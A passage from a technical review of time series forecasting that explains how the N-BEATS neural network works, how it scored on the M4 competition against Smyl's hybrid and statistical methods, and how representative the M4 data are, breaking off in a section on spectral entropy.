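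The organisers also agreed with Mike Gilliland of SAS that it was time to give up the belief that complex methods are no better than simple ones. They repeated, with apparent approval, his suggestion that ARIMA should be retired as well, but the M4 results give little reason to do so. The second- and fifth-placed entries both included ARIMA in their combinations, and the seventh did so for yearly data. On its own, automatic ARIMA was about as accurate as automatic exponential smoothing.

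Gilliland had also complained that forecasting in real businesses falls far short of what is possible. The organisers replied that forecasters would have to translate gains in accuracy into money to persuade companies to use better methods. They added that forecasters should be open about the uncertainty of every forecast.

For the next competition, M5, the organisers promised explanatory variables, to find out whether these improve on forecasts from past values alone. Fildes thought this question too broad, since researchers already knew that temperature helps to predict demand for energy and beer, and that a retailer's marketing plans help to predict its sales. He thought it more useful to ask under what conditions such information helps. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes a contest on retail sales with explanatory variables, groups of related series and many more machine learning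 entries. These changes removed several of the limits on what M4 could show.

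## How N-BEATS works and how it scored on M4

N-BEATS is a deep neural network that forecasts a series from its past values alone. Oreshkin and colleagues at the company Element AI and the research institute Mila designed it to challenge the M4 organisers' conclusion that forecasters should pursue hybrids and combinations of methods. Unlike Smyl's winning hybrid, N-BEATS contains no exponential smoothing and takes the raw values as input. An ensemble of these networks scored an OWA of 0.795 on the M4 test data, compared with 0.821 for Smyl's entry.

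### What a block computes

The network is a chain of blocks. The first block receives a window of the series' most recent values, two to seven times as long as the forecast horizon. For a monthly series, which has a horizon of 18 months, the window covers 36 to 126 months.

Each block passes its input through four fully connected layers. Every unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. From the last layer's output, the block calculates two lists of coefficients. One list, θᶠ, produces a forecast. The other, θᵇ, produces a reconstruction of the block's own input, known as the backcast. Each coefficient multiplies a pattern v, and the block adds up the results:

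forecast of the block: ŷ = Σ θᶠᵢ × vᶠᵢ

backcast of the block: x̂ = Σ θᵇᵢ × vᵇᵢ

The forecast patterns are as long as the horizon, and the backcast patterns are as long as the window. Mathematicians call a weighted sum of fixed patterns a basis expansion, which is the "BE" in N-BEATS.

Two more equations connect the blocks. If xₗ is the input of block number l, then:

input of the next block: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ − x̂ₗ

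final forecast: ŷ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ_L

Each block therefore works on what the earlier blocks have left over, and every block contributes part of the forecast.

Training depends only on the error of the final forecast, so the backcast does not have to match the input closely. A block can learn to subtract from its input whatever would make the later blocks' forecasts worse.

### A small series through two blocks

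Suppose a shop's umbrella sales over four half-years were 94, 110, 102 and 118, lower in summer than in winter, and we want to forecast the next two half-years. The coefficients in this example are made up, but a trained network would calculate them from the window.

The first block has two patterns, a constant and a straight line. Time t is 0 at the first forecast and increases by 0.5 per half-year, so the window runs from t = −2 to t = −0.5. Say the backcast coefficients are 116 and 8, and the forecast coefficients are 116 and 6:

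- backcast: 116 + 8t = 100, 104, 108, 112
- forecast: 116 + 6t = 116, 119

Because the two lists of coefficients can differ, the block can forecast slower growth than the window contains.

Subtracting the backcast from the sales leaves −6, 6, −6 and 6. The second block has one pattern, which alternates between −1 and 1, and its coefficient is 5 for both outputs.

| | Summer | Winter | Summer | Winter | Next summer | Next winter |
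|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to block 1 | 94 | 110 | 102 | 118 | | |
| Output of block 1 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 119 |
| Input to block 2 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 6 | | |
| Output of block 2 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Left over | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | | |
| Final forecast | | | | | 111 | 124 |

A third block would receive the leftover values and could add a further correction.

The subtraction also changes how the next block treats a particular series. Take a unit in that block's first layer, with weights w and constant b. It computes

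w · (x − x̂) + b = w · x + (b − w · x̂)

The right-hand side is what the unit would compute from x itself with a different constant. That constant varies from series to series, even though w and b stay fixed after training. In *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (2020), Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues interpret this as the network generating some of its parameters as it processes each series.

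The subtraction may therefore help N-BEATS adapt its forecasts to each series, which Smyl's method did with separate smoothing parameters.

### The generic and the interpretable version

Oreshkin and colleagues built two versions of N-BEATS. They used the generic version to test whether a network can forecast well without built-in knowledge of time series, and the interpretable version to test whether restricting the patterns to familiar shapes reduces accuracy.

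In the generic version, the patterns are weights that the network learns. The network has 30 blocks, each with its own weights and 512 units per layer, and is 150 layers deep counting each block's output layer. The learned patterns have no recognisable structure, so the individual blocks' forecasts are hard to interpret.

The interpretable version has only six blocks. The first three form a trend stack, whose forecasts are quadratic curves:

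trend = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t²

Here t runs from 0 to just below 1 over the horizon. The other three form a seasonality stack, which adds up waves:

seasonality = Σ (aᵢ cos 2πit + bᵢ sin 2πit), for i from 0 to H/2 − 1, rounded down

The wave with i = 1 completes one cycle over the horizon, the wave with i = 2 completes two, and so on. These waves are the terms of a Fourier series, the standard way to write a repeating pattern as a sum of waves. The three blocks of a stack share all their weights, which worked better on validation data than giving each block its own.

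The paper lists both versions' forecasts for six M4 series. One is a monthly series with a deep trough each year, scaled so that the largest actual value in the test period is 1:

| Month of the horizon | Actual | Trend | Seasonality | Interpretable forecast | Generic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.945 | −0.021 | 0.923 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.468 | 0.915 | −0.336 | 0.579 | 0.595 |
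| 12 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.011 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.383 | 0.849 | −0.226 | 0.623 | 0.625 |

The two versions' forecasts never differ by more than 0.036 on this series, and both predict too shallow a trough in the second year. The interpretable version also splits its forecast into a slow decline and a yearly dip.

The names "trend" and "seasonality" are somewhat loose. The trend can be read as a smooth curve, but the seasonality is better read as the rest of the forecast. With a horizon of 18 months, the seasonality stack has 17 independent patterns for 18 forecasts, so it can produce almost any shape. None of its waves has a period of 12 months, and nothing makes its output repeat after a year. In the example, its output is −0.336 in month 5 but −0.248 in month 17. It also includes a constant, so part of the series' level can end up in the "seasonality". For the yearly series among the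 six, which can have no seasonal pattern within the year, the seasonality stack still adds between 0.02 and 0.06 to each forecast.

### Training and the ensemble

Each network is a global model for one frequency, so a monthly network trains on all 48,000 monthly series and no others. The architecture is the same for all six frequencies, whereas Smyl had used different designs for different frequencies.

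To make a training example, the program picks a random series and a random starting point near the end of its training data. The values after that point are the target, and the window before it is the input. For yearly, quarterly and monthly series, the starting point comes from the last one and a half horizons (27 months for a monthly series), so the networks learn mainly to forecast recent stretches. For weekly, daily and hourly series, which are much less numerous, it comes from the last ten horizons.

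Training updates the weights after every batch of 1,024 examples and lasts 15,000 batches for the three large groups and 5,000 for the three small ones. A monthly network trains on about 15 million examples, or roughly 12 for each available combination of series and starting point.

The final forecast comes from an ensemble whose members differ in three ways:

- **Window length.** There are six lengths, from two to seven horizons.
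- **Loss function.** This is the error that training minimises. Some networks use sMAPE, some MASE and some MAPE, the ordinary percentage error.
- **Random choices.** Each combination of window and loss has ten networks, trained with different random draws.

This makes 6 × 3 × 10 = 180 networks for each frequency. At each future step, the ensemble's forecast is the median of the 180 forecasts, so a few extreme ones have little influence. If five networks forecast umbrella sales of 70, 72, 73, 75 and 110, the median is 73 and the mean is 80.

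With sMAPE and MASE among the loss functions, N-BEATS trained largely on M4's own measures, as the runner-up had.

Neural network developers often limit overfitting with dropout, which switches off random units during training, or with a penalty on large weights. Oreshkin and colleagues found that these techniques improved single networks but made the ensemble worse. They don't explain why, but the techniques may have made the networks' errors more alike, so that taking the median cancelled less of the error.

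The N-BEATS team chose the hyperparameters, settings such as the number of blocks and the length of training, by validating on the last horizon of each series' training data. They then retrained the networks with those settings on all the training data and forecast the test values.

### Cost and ensemble size

One version of N-BEATS consists of 1,080 separately trained networks across the six frequencies. In *Neural Forecasting at Scale*, Chatigny, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained them with the public code and counted 28.5 billion parameters in the generic version, about 26 million per network. Training the generic version took 11,773 minutes, or about eight days, on a single graphics card. (Their introduction gives nearly the same number in hours, which doesn't fit the average of about 12 minutes per generic network.) The interpretable version took about five days. Smyl's method took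 six days in the organisers' rerun, though on different hardware.

Most of this effort brings little benefit. According to Oreshkin and colleagues, 18 networks per frequency come within 0.5% of the OWA of all 180. Chatigny and colleagues went further and trained only six per frequency, one for each window length, all with MAPE as the loss:

| Networks per frequency | Generic OWA | Interpretable OWA | Training time on one graphics card |
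|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 7 hours (generic), 4.7 hours (interpretable) |
| 180 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 8 days (generic), 5 days (interpretable) |

Even the six-network ensembles scored better than Smyl's entry.

Later papers often use the name N-BEATS for a single network. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), for example, uses it for one global network for monthly M4 series with a fixed window of 48 months. The published M4 scores are for the ensembles, so they are not a fair guide to how well one such network performs.

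### The scores on M4

Oreshkin and colleagues compared N-BEATS with the best entry of each kind in M4. These are the OWA scores, with weekly, daily and hourly series grouped as "other":

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pure machine learning entry | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.991 | 0.915 |
| Best single statistical method | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.861 |
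| Runner-up (weighted combination) | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.914 | 0.838 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
| N-BEATS, interpretable | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS, both versions | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 |

The last row shows the ensemble that takes the median forecast of the networks of both versions, 360 per frequency. Its OWA is 0.026 (3.2%) lower than Smyl's, which was 0.017 lower than the runner-up's. All three N-BEATS ensembles beat Smyl's method in each of the four groups.

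The improvement over Smyl is smaller on sMAPE than on MASE. The combined ensemble's average sMAPE is 11.135, which is 2.1% lower than Smyl's 11.374. Its average MASE, worked out from its OWA, is about 1.47, which is about 4% lower than Smyl's 1.536.

The generic and interpretable models scored almost the same. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.799 for both and 0.797 for their combination. In the rerun by Chatigny and colleagues, the interpretable model did slightly better, at 0.795 against 0.798, and the combination scored 0.793. Restricting the patterns therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on M4, although this was not a demanding test because the seasonality stack is so flexible.

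The rerun shows that the result does not depend on one lucky training run. Oreshkin co-authored the rerun, so it was not an independent replication. It also used a "lighter" version of the original program, which Oreshkin and colleagues describe as sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the original.

The rerun also helps explain the unusual MASE formula in the N-BEATS paper, which includes the test values in the denominator. Chatigny and colleagues printed the same formula in an early version of their paper and later replaced it with M4's formula, but their scores stayed the same. The mistake was therefore probably only in the printed formula.

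N-BEATS, whose OWA was 3% lower than that of Smyl's method, seems to be slightly better at forecasting the same kinds of series. Chatigny and colleagues found that N-BEATS had a MASE below 1 on 55.9% of the series, compared with 53.3% for Smyl's method and 43.3% for Naïve2. N-BEATS correctly predicted whether a series would be above or below its last known value 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Smyl's method. When they mapped the series by their statistical features, the two methods did well and badly in much the same areas.

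These scores are still competitive. *Foundation or Formula?* tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on the official test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series. TimesFM-3 performed as well as the entries that ranked fifth to seventh in 2018, but worse than the four best. That comparison did not include N-BEATS, but N-BEATS has a lower monthly OWA than Smyl's winning entry.

### Where N-BEATS gained and where it lost

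M4 has 31 combinations of frequency and subject area. For each one, Oreshkin and colleagues subtracted Smyl's average sMAPE from that of N-BEATS, so a negative number favours N-BEATS:

| | Demographic | Finance | Industry | Macro | Micro | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | −0.749† | −0.337† | −0.065 | −0.386† | −0.168† | −0.157 |
| Quarterly | −0.651† | −0.281† | −0.328† | −0.712† | −0.523† | −0.029 |
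| Monthly | −0.185† | −0.379† | −0.419† | 0.089 | 0.338† | −0.279 |
| Weekly | −0.336 | −1.075† | −0.937 | −1.627 | −3.029† | −1.193 |
| Daily | 0.191 | −0.098† | −0.124† | −0.026 | −0.367† | −0.037 |
| Hourly | | | | | | −1.132† |

A dagger marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 99% level in a paired t-test. This test takes the difference between the two methods' errors on each series and checks whether the average difference is large compared with its standard error.

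N-BEATS was significantly better in 18 of the 31 cells and Smyl's method in one. In the other 12 the difference could be chance, although N-BEATS did better in ten of them. Some of these cells contain too few series to show which method is better, such as the six weekly industrial series and the ten daily demographic ones.

The exception is monthly microeconomic series, a large group of 10,975, where the sMAPE of N-BEATS was 0.338 percentage points higher. That difference is about ten times its standard error of 0.034, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. N-BEATS was also slightly worse on monthly macroeconomic series, though not significantly. Its losses on these two groups cancel almost half of its gains on the other monthly series, leaving it only 0.10 points ahead on monthly data overall.

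The reason for the loss is unclear. Smyl's network may have benefited from receiving each series' subject area as an input, which N-BEATS did not receive, but N-BEATS did well without it on yearly and quarterly microeconomic series.

For monthly company data, this cell is therefore a better guide to choosing between the two methods than the overall score. For quarterly data the choice is easier, because N-BEATS was significantly better in every subject area except the small "other" group.

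### Results on M3 and tourism data

Oreshkin and colleagues also tested N-BEATS on the M3 data and on 1,311 tourism series from an earlier forecasting competition. The combined ensemble did better than the previous best on both:

| Data | Measure | N-BEATS | Best earlier result | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | sMAPE | 12.37 | 12.71 | 13.01 |
| Tourism | MAPE | 18.52 | 19.35 | 20.88 |

On the yearly series in M3, N-BEATS was less accurate than an earlier method that Smyl had developed with a colleague, with an sMAPE of 15.93 against 15.23.

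N-BEATS used the same blocks and layers for M3 and tourism as for M4, but different training settings. The generic version trained for only 20 batches on the yearly M3 series and 30 on the yearly tourism series, compared with 15,000 on the yearly M4 series. For tourism, all the networks used MAPE as the loss because it gave the best validation scores. These results are good evidence that the architecture works on other collections of business and economic series, but they also show that it needs new training settings for each collection.

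### What happens without parts of the design

To find out which parts of the network matter, Oreshkin and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part and measure the effect.

The first set of tests used the validation data and varied the number of blocks. A generic network had an sMAPE of 11.154 with one block, 10.998 with nine and 10.937 with 30. Using 30 blocks instead of one therefore reduced the error by about 2%, and most of that reduction came from the first nine blocks.

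The researchers compared interpretable networks with two blocks each, so that only the choice of patterns differed. Two trend blocks had an sMAPE of 11.572, two seasonality blocks 11.189, and one of each 11.040, which suggests that the two kinds of pattern complement each other. The good result for seasonality alone is consistent with that stack's ability to produce almost any shape.

The second set concerned the connections between blocks. It used ensembles of 18 networks and the M4 test data, and kept the number of layers the same throughout. These are the overall OWA scores:

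| Design | Generic | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Full N-BEATS | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Backcast subtracted, but only the last block makes the forecast | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| No subtraction: each block receives the previous block's backcast | 0.819 | 0.833 |
| No subtraction: every block receives the original window | 0.822 | 0.821 |
| Neither subtraction nor summed forecasts | 1.030 | 0.922 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the model adds up its blocks' forecasts, and doing so lowers the OWA by 0.008 in both versions. In the interpretable version, the last block belongs to the seasonality stack, so that stack can evidently produce a good forecast, including the trend, without a direct contribution from the trend stack.

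The third and fourth rows keep the summed forecasts but remove the subtraction. They differ in what the later blocks receive. In the fourth row, the blocks all work in parallel on the same window, so they cannot build on one another. Removing the subtraction raises the generic version's OWA by 0.016 to 0.019, or about 2%, in both rows. The subtraction improves accuracy roughly twice as much as the summing does.

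The last row is an ordinary deep network, in which each block passes its output to the next. In this design, the generic version does worse than Naïve2. Very deep networks are hard to train without shortcuts between layers, and this one has 150 layers. The result shows that such a network needs some kind of shortcut, but it is weak evidence for the particular shortcuts in N-BEATS, since keeping either one brings the OWA down to 0.822 or less. The interpretable version has far fewer layers, and its accuracy drops less. On yearly series, its OWA is 0.771 in both the full and the stripped-down design.

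Every design ran with the settings that suited full N-BEATS, so the alternatives might have done somewhat better with settings of their own.

The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where the generic version without the subtraction still scores 0.822, almost identical to Smyl's winning entry and far better than the best pure machine learning entry in M4. Most of the improvement over that machine learning entry must therefore come from something other than the subtraction, such as the way N-BEATS samples its training examples, the loss functions or the use of an ensemble. The ablations do not separate these effects. Chatigny and colleagues narrowed the list a little by training six-network ensembles on MAPE alone. These ensembles still beat Smyl's entry, so N-BEATS did not need to train on M4's own measures to do so.

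## Why the N-BEATS result mattered and how far it reaches

N-BEATS disproved the M4 organisers' conclusion that pure machine learning could not compete on this kind of data. It did not contradict their advice to combine forecasts, because N-BEATS itself combines 180 networks per frequency. The evidence is weaker for its developers' broader claim that deep learning needs no parts designed for forecasting.

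### The claims on each side

Oreshkin and colleagues noted that the organisers' advice to pursue hybrids and combinations relied on Smyl's win, and that Smyl's method depended heavily on exponential smoothing. They set out to match its performance without exponential smoothing, and called their result a "long-missing proof of concept for the use of pure ML".

If pure neural networks could beat every M4 entry, the six pure machine learning entries must have done poorly because of how their teams built and trained them.

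The advice to combine forecasts was stronger after N-BEATS. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, observed that individual N-BEATS networks were relatively inaccurate on the M3 data, although their ensembles did very well. N-BEATS showed only that a combination does not have to include a statistical model.

The developers claimed more broadly that standard deep learning components "are by themselves sufficient to solve a wide range of forecasting problems". This fairly describes the generic version's architecture, which has no seasonal adjustment and does not rescale its input. But the training procedure uses a good deal of forecasting knowledge. Each frequency has its own networks, the training examples come mostly from the recent past, and one of the loss functions, MASE, includes the length of the seasonal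 cycle.

The separation by frequency may matter a lot. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman trained simple networks on all 100,000 M4 series, using the last 12 values to forecast the next one:

| Method | MASE, one step ahead |
|---|---|
| One network for all frequencies | 0.815 |
| One network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One network, given the frequency and other features of each series | 0.760 |
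| ARIMA, fitted to each series | 0.762 |

Separating the frequencies reduced the error by 6%. Without any information about frequency, the network did clearly worse than ARIMA.

### Where statistical methods still do better

N-BEATS beat statistical methods on M4's overall score, but the third-placed entry, a weighted combination of statistical methods, did better on the weekly, daily and hourly series. In the scores that Chatigny and colleagues list, its OWA on these series was 0.742, which is 12% lower than the 0.840 of the combined N-BEATS ensemble. The overall result therefore does not show that neural networks beat statistical methods in general, or even throughout M4. Oreshkin and colleagues included the statistical entry in their overall comparison but left it out of their breakdown by frequency, where they wrote that N-BEATS outperformed all other approaches. The 5,000 weekly, daily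 and hourly series have little effect on the overall score, but they matter to anyone who forecasts weekly or daily data.

The horizon matters too. In their 2022 study, Makridakis and colleagues tested four deep learning architectures from Amazon's GluonTS toolkit, training 50 networks of each. They compared the median forecast of all 200 networks with the median of just two statistical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. These are the sMAPE errors on 1,045 monthly M3 series:

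| Months ahead | Two statistical methods | 200 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.91 | 8.55 |
| 6 | 9.45 | 8.87 |
| 12 | 10.73 | 10.06 |
| 18 | 15.07 | 13.81 |

The researchers suspected that the difference arose because statistical methods usually minimise the error one step ahead, whereas these networks minimised it over the whole horizon. To check, they fitted Holt's method both ways. The one-step version forecast better at short horizons and the 18-step version at long ones.

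N-BEATS also trains on the whole horizon, so it may lose some accuracy in the first month or two. M4's score averages over all 18 months, so it would not show this loss. A shop that reorders umbrellas every month should therefore compare methods on their one-month-ahead forecasts.

### Hindsight and the replies to it

Smyl and the other entrants had forecast without seeing the test data, whereas the N-BEATS team worked when the test set was public and could also read how the winners had done it. The team knew that networks trained across many series had done well and that averaging many networks helped, which entrants in early 2018 had to guess.

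The developers' main safeguard was to choose their settings on a separate validation period. This protects against tuning to the test values only if the team did not revise the design after seeing test scores, which outsiders cannot check. Direct tuning is still unlikely to explain the result. The published versions of N-BEATS differ by a few thousandths of OWA, so picking the luckiest one would not produce the 0.026 lead over Smyl. Knowing which general approach had worked was probably a bigger advantage, and a validation period cannot remove it.

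The second safeguard was to use the same architecture on other data. Besides M3 and the tourism series, Oreshkin and colleagues tested N-BEATS on the hourly electricity use of 370 customers and the hourly occupancy of 963 motorway lanes. They changed only the window length and the amount of training. The measure was the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values, and the other methods were neural forecasting models from Amazon:

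| Data and test period | N-BEATS | Amazon model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, from September 2014 | 0.067 | 0.07 (DeepAR) |
| Electricity, from March 2014 | 0.067 | 0.112 (Deep Factors) |
| Traffic, from June 2008 | 0.114 | 0.17 (DeepAR) |
| Traffic, from January 2008 | 0.230 | 0.225 (Deep Factors) |

N-BEATS did better in three of the four comparisons, even though it did not use the hour or the day of the week as inputs. These results make it unlikely that the design works only because of some peculiarity of M4. They do not remove the advantage of hindsight, because these test sets were also public.

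N-BEATS keeps nearly all its accuracy with 18 networks per frequency and still beats Smyl's score with six. This weakens another objection, that N-BEATS won by sheer number of networks. Smyl's entry also averaged many networks, and M4 set no limit on computing.

N-BEATS has also been useful in a blind test. Chatigny and colleagues note that the runner-up in the M5 competition used N-BEATS as a core part of its solution.

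### Training across series as an explanation

Much of the improvement over earlier neural networks probably comes from training one model on many series. M4's two benchmark networks, which the organisers trained on one series at a time, had OWAs of 1.482 and 1.642. These networks were also small and simple, so comparing them with N-BEATS does not isolate the effect of training across series.

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* gives a theoretical reason to expect a large effect. It starts from a standard result in learning theory:

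E_out < E_in + √[(log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2N]

E_in is the average error on the data used for fitting, and E_out is the expected error on new data, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. |H| is the number of functions the method can choose from, and N is the number of observations. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A method with more functions to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the past by luck, so E_out can be much larger than E_in.

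Suppose a local method picks one of ten forecasting functions for each of the 23,000 yearly M4 series. There are 10^23,000 possible combinations, so log |H| is about 53,000. A global method that picks one of the same ten functions for all the series has a log |H| of 2.3. It could choose among 10^23,000 functions before its bound became as loose as the local method's. In this sense, a single network with thousands of parameters can be simpler than exponential smoothing fitted separately to every series.

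The bound is a worst case and assumes that the series are independent. That assumption is doubtful for M4 because many economic series go through the same recessions. The paper's experiments are more persuasive. On data from M4 and three other competitions, the local methods fitted the training data better than the global methods did, but the local methods' errors grew more on new data.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted a single second-degree polynomial in the last 12 values, with 24 coefficients, to all 23,000 yearly M4 series. Its MASE of 3.01 would have ranked second in the competition. A plain deep network would have ranked third on the quarterly series. Neither method used an ensemble, tuning or seasonal adjustment. Their paper reports test errors for many combinations of model and window length, so picking the best results afterwards somewhat overstates the methods' accuracy.

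The series do not even have to be similar. When the two researchers split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each group, the ten models together forecast better than both a single model for all the series and the local methods.

But training across series is not enough by itself. Makridakis and colleagues fitted a global linear model to the M3 data and got an sMAPE of 16.99, worse than Naïve2's 15.46. They attributed this to the difficulty of capturing many seasonal patterns with one linear equation. The window length may also have contributed. Their quarterly model used the last eight values, exactly two years, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman had found that global linear models often do badly when the window is a whole number of years.

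The M4 organisers came to see training across series as important. Three of them co-wrote *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods* (Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021), which calls it "one of the most promising innovations of M4" and studies it using several neural networks the team built. The top two M4 entries had both learned from many series, so their success is at least as good evidence for training across series as it is for hybrid methods.

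Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six contests on the data science platform Kaggle, four of them about retail sales. Ensembles of models trained across series tended to beat local methods there too. The final rankings used data that the contestants had not seen, which rules out hindsight. But the contestants could usually draw on extra information such as promotions and holidays, so these contests do not show how much training across series contributed.

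The N-BEATS architecture therefore plays a modest role. In its developers' ablations, removing the subtraction between blocks raised the generic version's OWA by only about 2%.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Besides rerunning the original N-BEATS, Chatigny and colleagues tried several variants on M4. In one, they divided each input window by its largest value, which helps a trained network forecast series from other collections but raised the OWA by about 0.01. In another, networks with different window lengths shared most of their layers. The full-size ensembles had OWAs from 0.793 to 0.819, all better than Smyl's 0.821, so the result holds under moderate changes to the design. A full retraining by a team without Oreshkin would be stronger evidence.

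Support from less sympathetic researchers comes from the M3 study by Makridakis and colleagues, who had found in 2018 that machine learning did worse than statistical methods. Their ensemble of GluonTS networks did slightly better than the published N-BEATS result on all 3,003 series:

| Method | sMAPE on M3 |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of four architectures, 200 networks | 12.27 |
| N-BEATS, both versions | 12.37 |
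| DeepAR, 50 networks | 12.71 |
| Median of ARIMA and exponential smoothing | 13.04 |
| Theta | 13.05 |
| Feed-forward network, 50 networks | 13.37 |
| Transformer, 50 networks | 13.42 |
| WaveNet, 50 networks | 13.96 |

This confirms the main point of the N-BEATS paper, that pure neural networks can beat strong statistical methods on business and economic series. It also suggests that other architectures can do so. On their own, three of the four GluonTS architectures did worse than Theta, even with 50 networks each, so deep learning does not guarantee a better forecast. The researchers repeated the test from two forecast origins and again found the networks ahead, with an error of 12.60 against 13.50.

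The organisers defended their earlier conclusion by saying that deep learning for forecasting was still new in early 2017. They added that no M4 participant had used a deep learning model, which is hard to reconcile with the multi-layer LSTM in Smyl's winning entry.

### What the extra accuracy costs

Chatigny and colleagues compared computing times on the whole of M4. The times for the competition entries come from the organisers' reruns on other hardware, so only large differences mean much:

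| Method | OWA | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 0.897 | 7 minutes |
| N-BEATS, 6 window lengths with shared layers | 0.820 | 1.7 hours |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.821 | 5.6 days |
| N-BEATS, generic, 180 networks per frequency | 0.798 | 8.2 days |
| Third-placed statistical combination | 0.841 | 27.5 days |
| Runner-up | 0.838 | 32 days |

The small version of N-BEATS has an OWA 8.6% lower than Theta's and takes less than two hours on one graphics card. The full ensemble lowers the OWA by another 2.7% but takes over 100 times as long, so the small version is the better choice for most users. Combining statistical methods can also take a lot of computing time, as it did for the third-placed entry.

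Neural networks seem to need more computing time for the accuracy they add when the collection is small. For the 1,045 monthly M3 series, Makridakis and colleagues needed 20,680 minutes to train their 200 networks and produce the forecasts, compared with 78 minutes for the two statistical methods. Searching for good settings took a further 7,289 hours. The networks' sMAPE was 5.1% lower and their MASE 2.3% lower. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200.

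Global models have an advantage on large collections because their training time does not have to grow in proportion to the number of series, whereas a local method has to fit each series separately. N-BEATS trained for the same number of batches on 24,000 quarterly series as on 48,000 monthly ones.

But local methods can also be made to need less computing. Fotios Petropoulos and Evangelos Spiliotis report in the practitioners' journal Foresight (2025) that cutting the candidate versions of exponential smoothing from 30 to eight reduced computing time by 70%. Accuracy on about 50,000 monthly series from three M competitions improved by 10% on MASE. They estimate that the smaller set could save a large online retailer about $1 million a year in computing. They also found that for most series it was best to choose a new version only every four to eight months. They did not test N-BEATS, but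 their results make local methods a more attractive alternative to it.

### N-BEATS and newer models

Many recent papers use the name N-BEATS for a single network, so a time series foundation model that beats "N-BEATS" has not necessarily beaten the ensemble that scored 0.795 on M4.

The N-BEATS ensemble probably still forecasts M4's monthly series better than Google's TimesFM-3, though the evidence is indirect. The ensemble also had the advantage of training on 48,000 series from the same collection. TimesFM-3 needs no such training, which makes it much easier to use on a new problem.

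N-HiTS, a 2022 successor to N-BEATS, has blocks that work at different time resolutions, so long forecasts need less computation. It came second of 25 methods in a study that used data from the labour marketplace Field Nation. This is a good result for the N-BEATS family, but it comes from one company's data and does not show how well the original N-BEATS ensemble would have performed.

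## Whether the M4 series were representative and clean

M4's ranking helps a company choose a method only if the M4 series resemble those it has to forecast. Critics doubted that they do, because M4 has few daily or hourly series, leaves out products with many days of zero sales and provides almost no information beyond past values. The daily series also contain copied data. About a quarter closely match part of another series or an earlier part of themselves, and a team of students used such matches to forecast hundreds of series almost exactly. These copies have only a small effect on M4's overall score.

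### What practitioners missed in the data

Chris Fry and Michael Brundage, who worked on forecasting at Google, praised M4 but found it unlike the problems they had to solve. Almost half of its series are monthly, and Fry and Brundage asked how the organisers had chosen the mix of frequencies. At Google they more often forecast daily, hourly or even five-minute data. Such series can have several seasonal patterns at once, by hour, weekday and week of the year, and can also be affected by holidays whose dates change from year to year.

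The mix of frequencies matters because different methods do well at different frequencies. In *Forecasting with high frequency data*, Hong (2020) noted that the teams' rankings differ notably from one frequency to another. Only 414 of the series are hourly, so a method could do badly on all of them and still win.

Fry and Brundage also regretted the lack of hierarchies. A retailer's sales of each umbrella model add up to its total umbrella sales, and its shops' sales add up to the national figure. Forecasters can use these links, but most M4 series have no known connection to one another. Fry and Brundage thought the lack of explanatory variables might be one reason machine learning had done well in contests on Kaggle but not in the M competitions.

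Their last complaint was that M4's data were too clean. Some of the series they knew from industry were mostly zeros, some never changed, and some had almost no history. M4's selection rules kept such series out. According to Bojer and Meldgaard's *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020), an earlier version of their review, the organisers excluded series with missing values and intermittent series, which have only occasional sales, and required more than three full seasonal cycles for every frequency except weekly. In four of the six Kaggle datasets Bojer and Meldgaard examined, more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree.

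Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, called the omission of intermittent series a "sin". They wrote that spare parts, which typically sell intermittently, make up 60% of any inventory. They gave no source for that figure, and it must vary widely between, for example, a car dealer and a grocer. But intermittent demand is clearly common, and M4 cannot show which methods forecast it well.

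M4 contains some difficult series. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) classifies 18% of the M4 series as erratic, meaning that their values vary widely in size. Among the monthly series, the share is only 6%.

### Spectral entropy and the Wikipedia series

Fry and Brundage wanted to show how much M4 differed from their own kind of data, so they compared it with 145,000 series of daily visits to Wikipedia pages, which Google had used for a Kaggle contest in 2017. They mainly compared spectral entropy, which indicates how irregular a series is.

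The calculation treats a series as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. Let pₖ be the share of the series' variation that comes from wave k, and K the number of waves. Then:

spectral entropy = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log K

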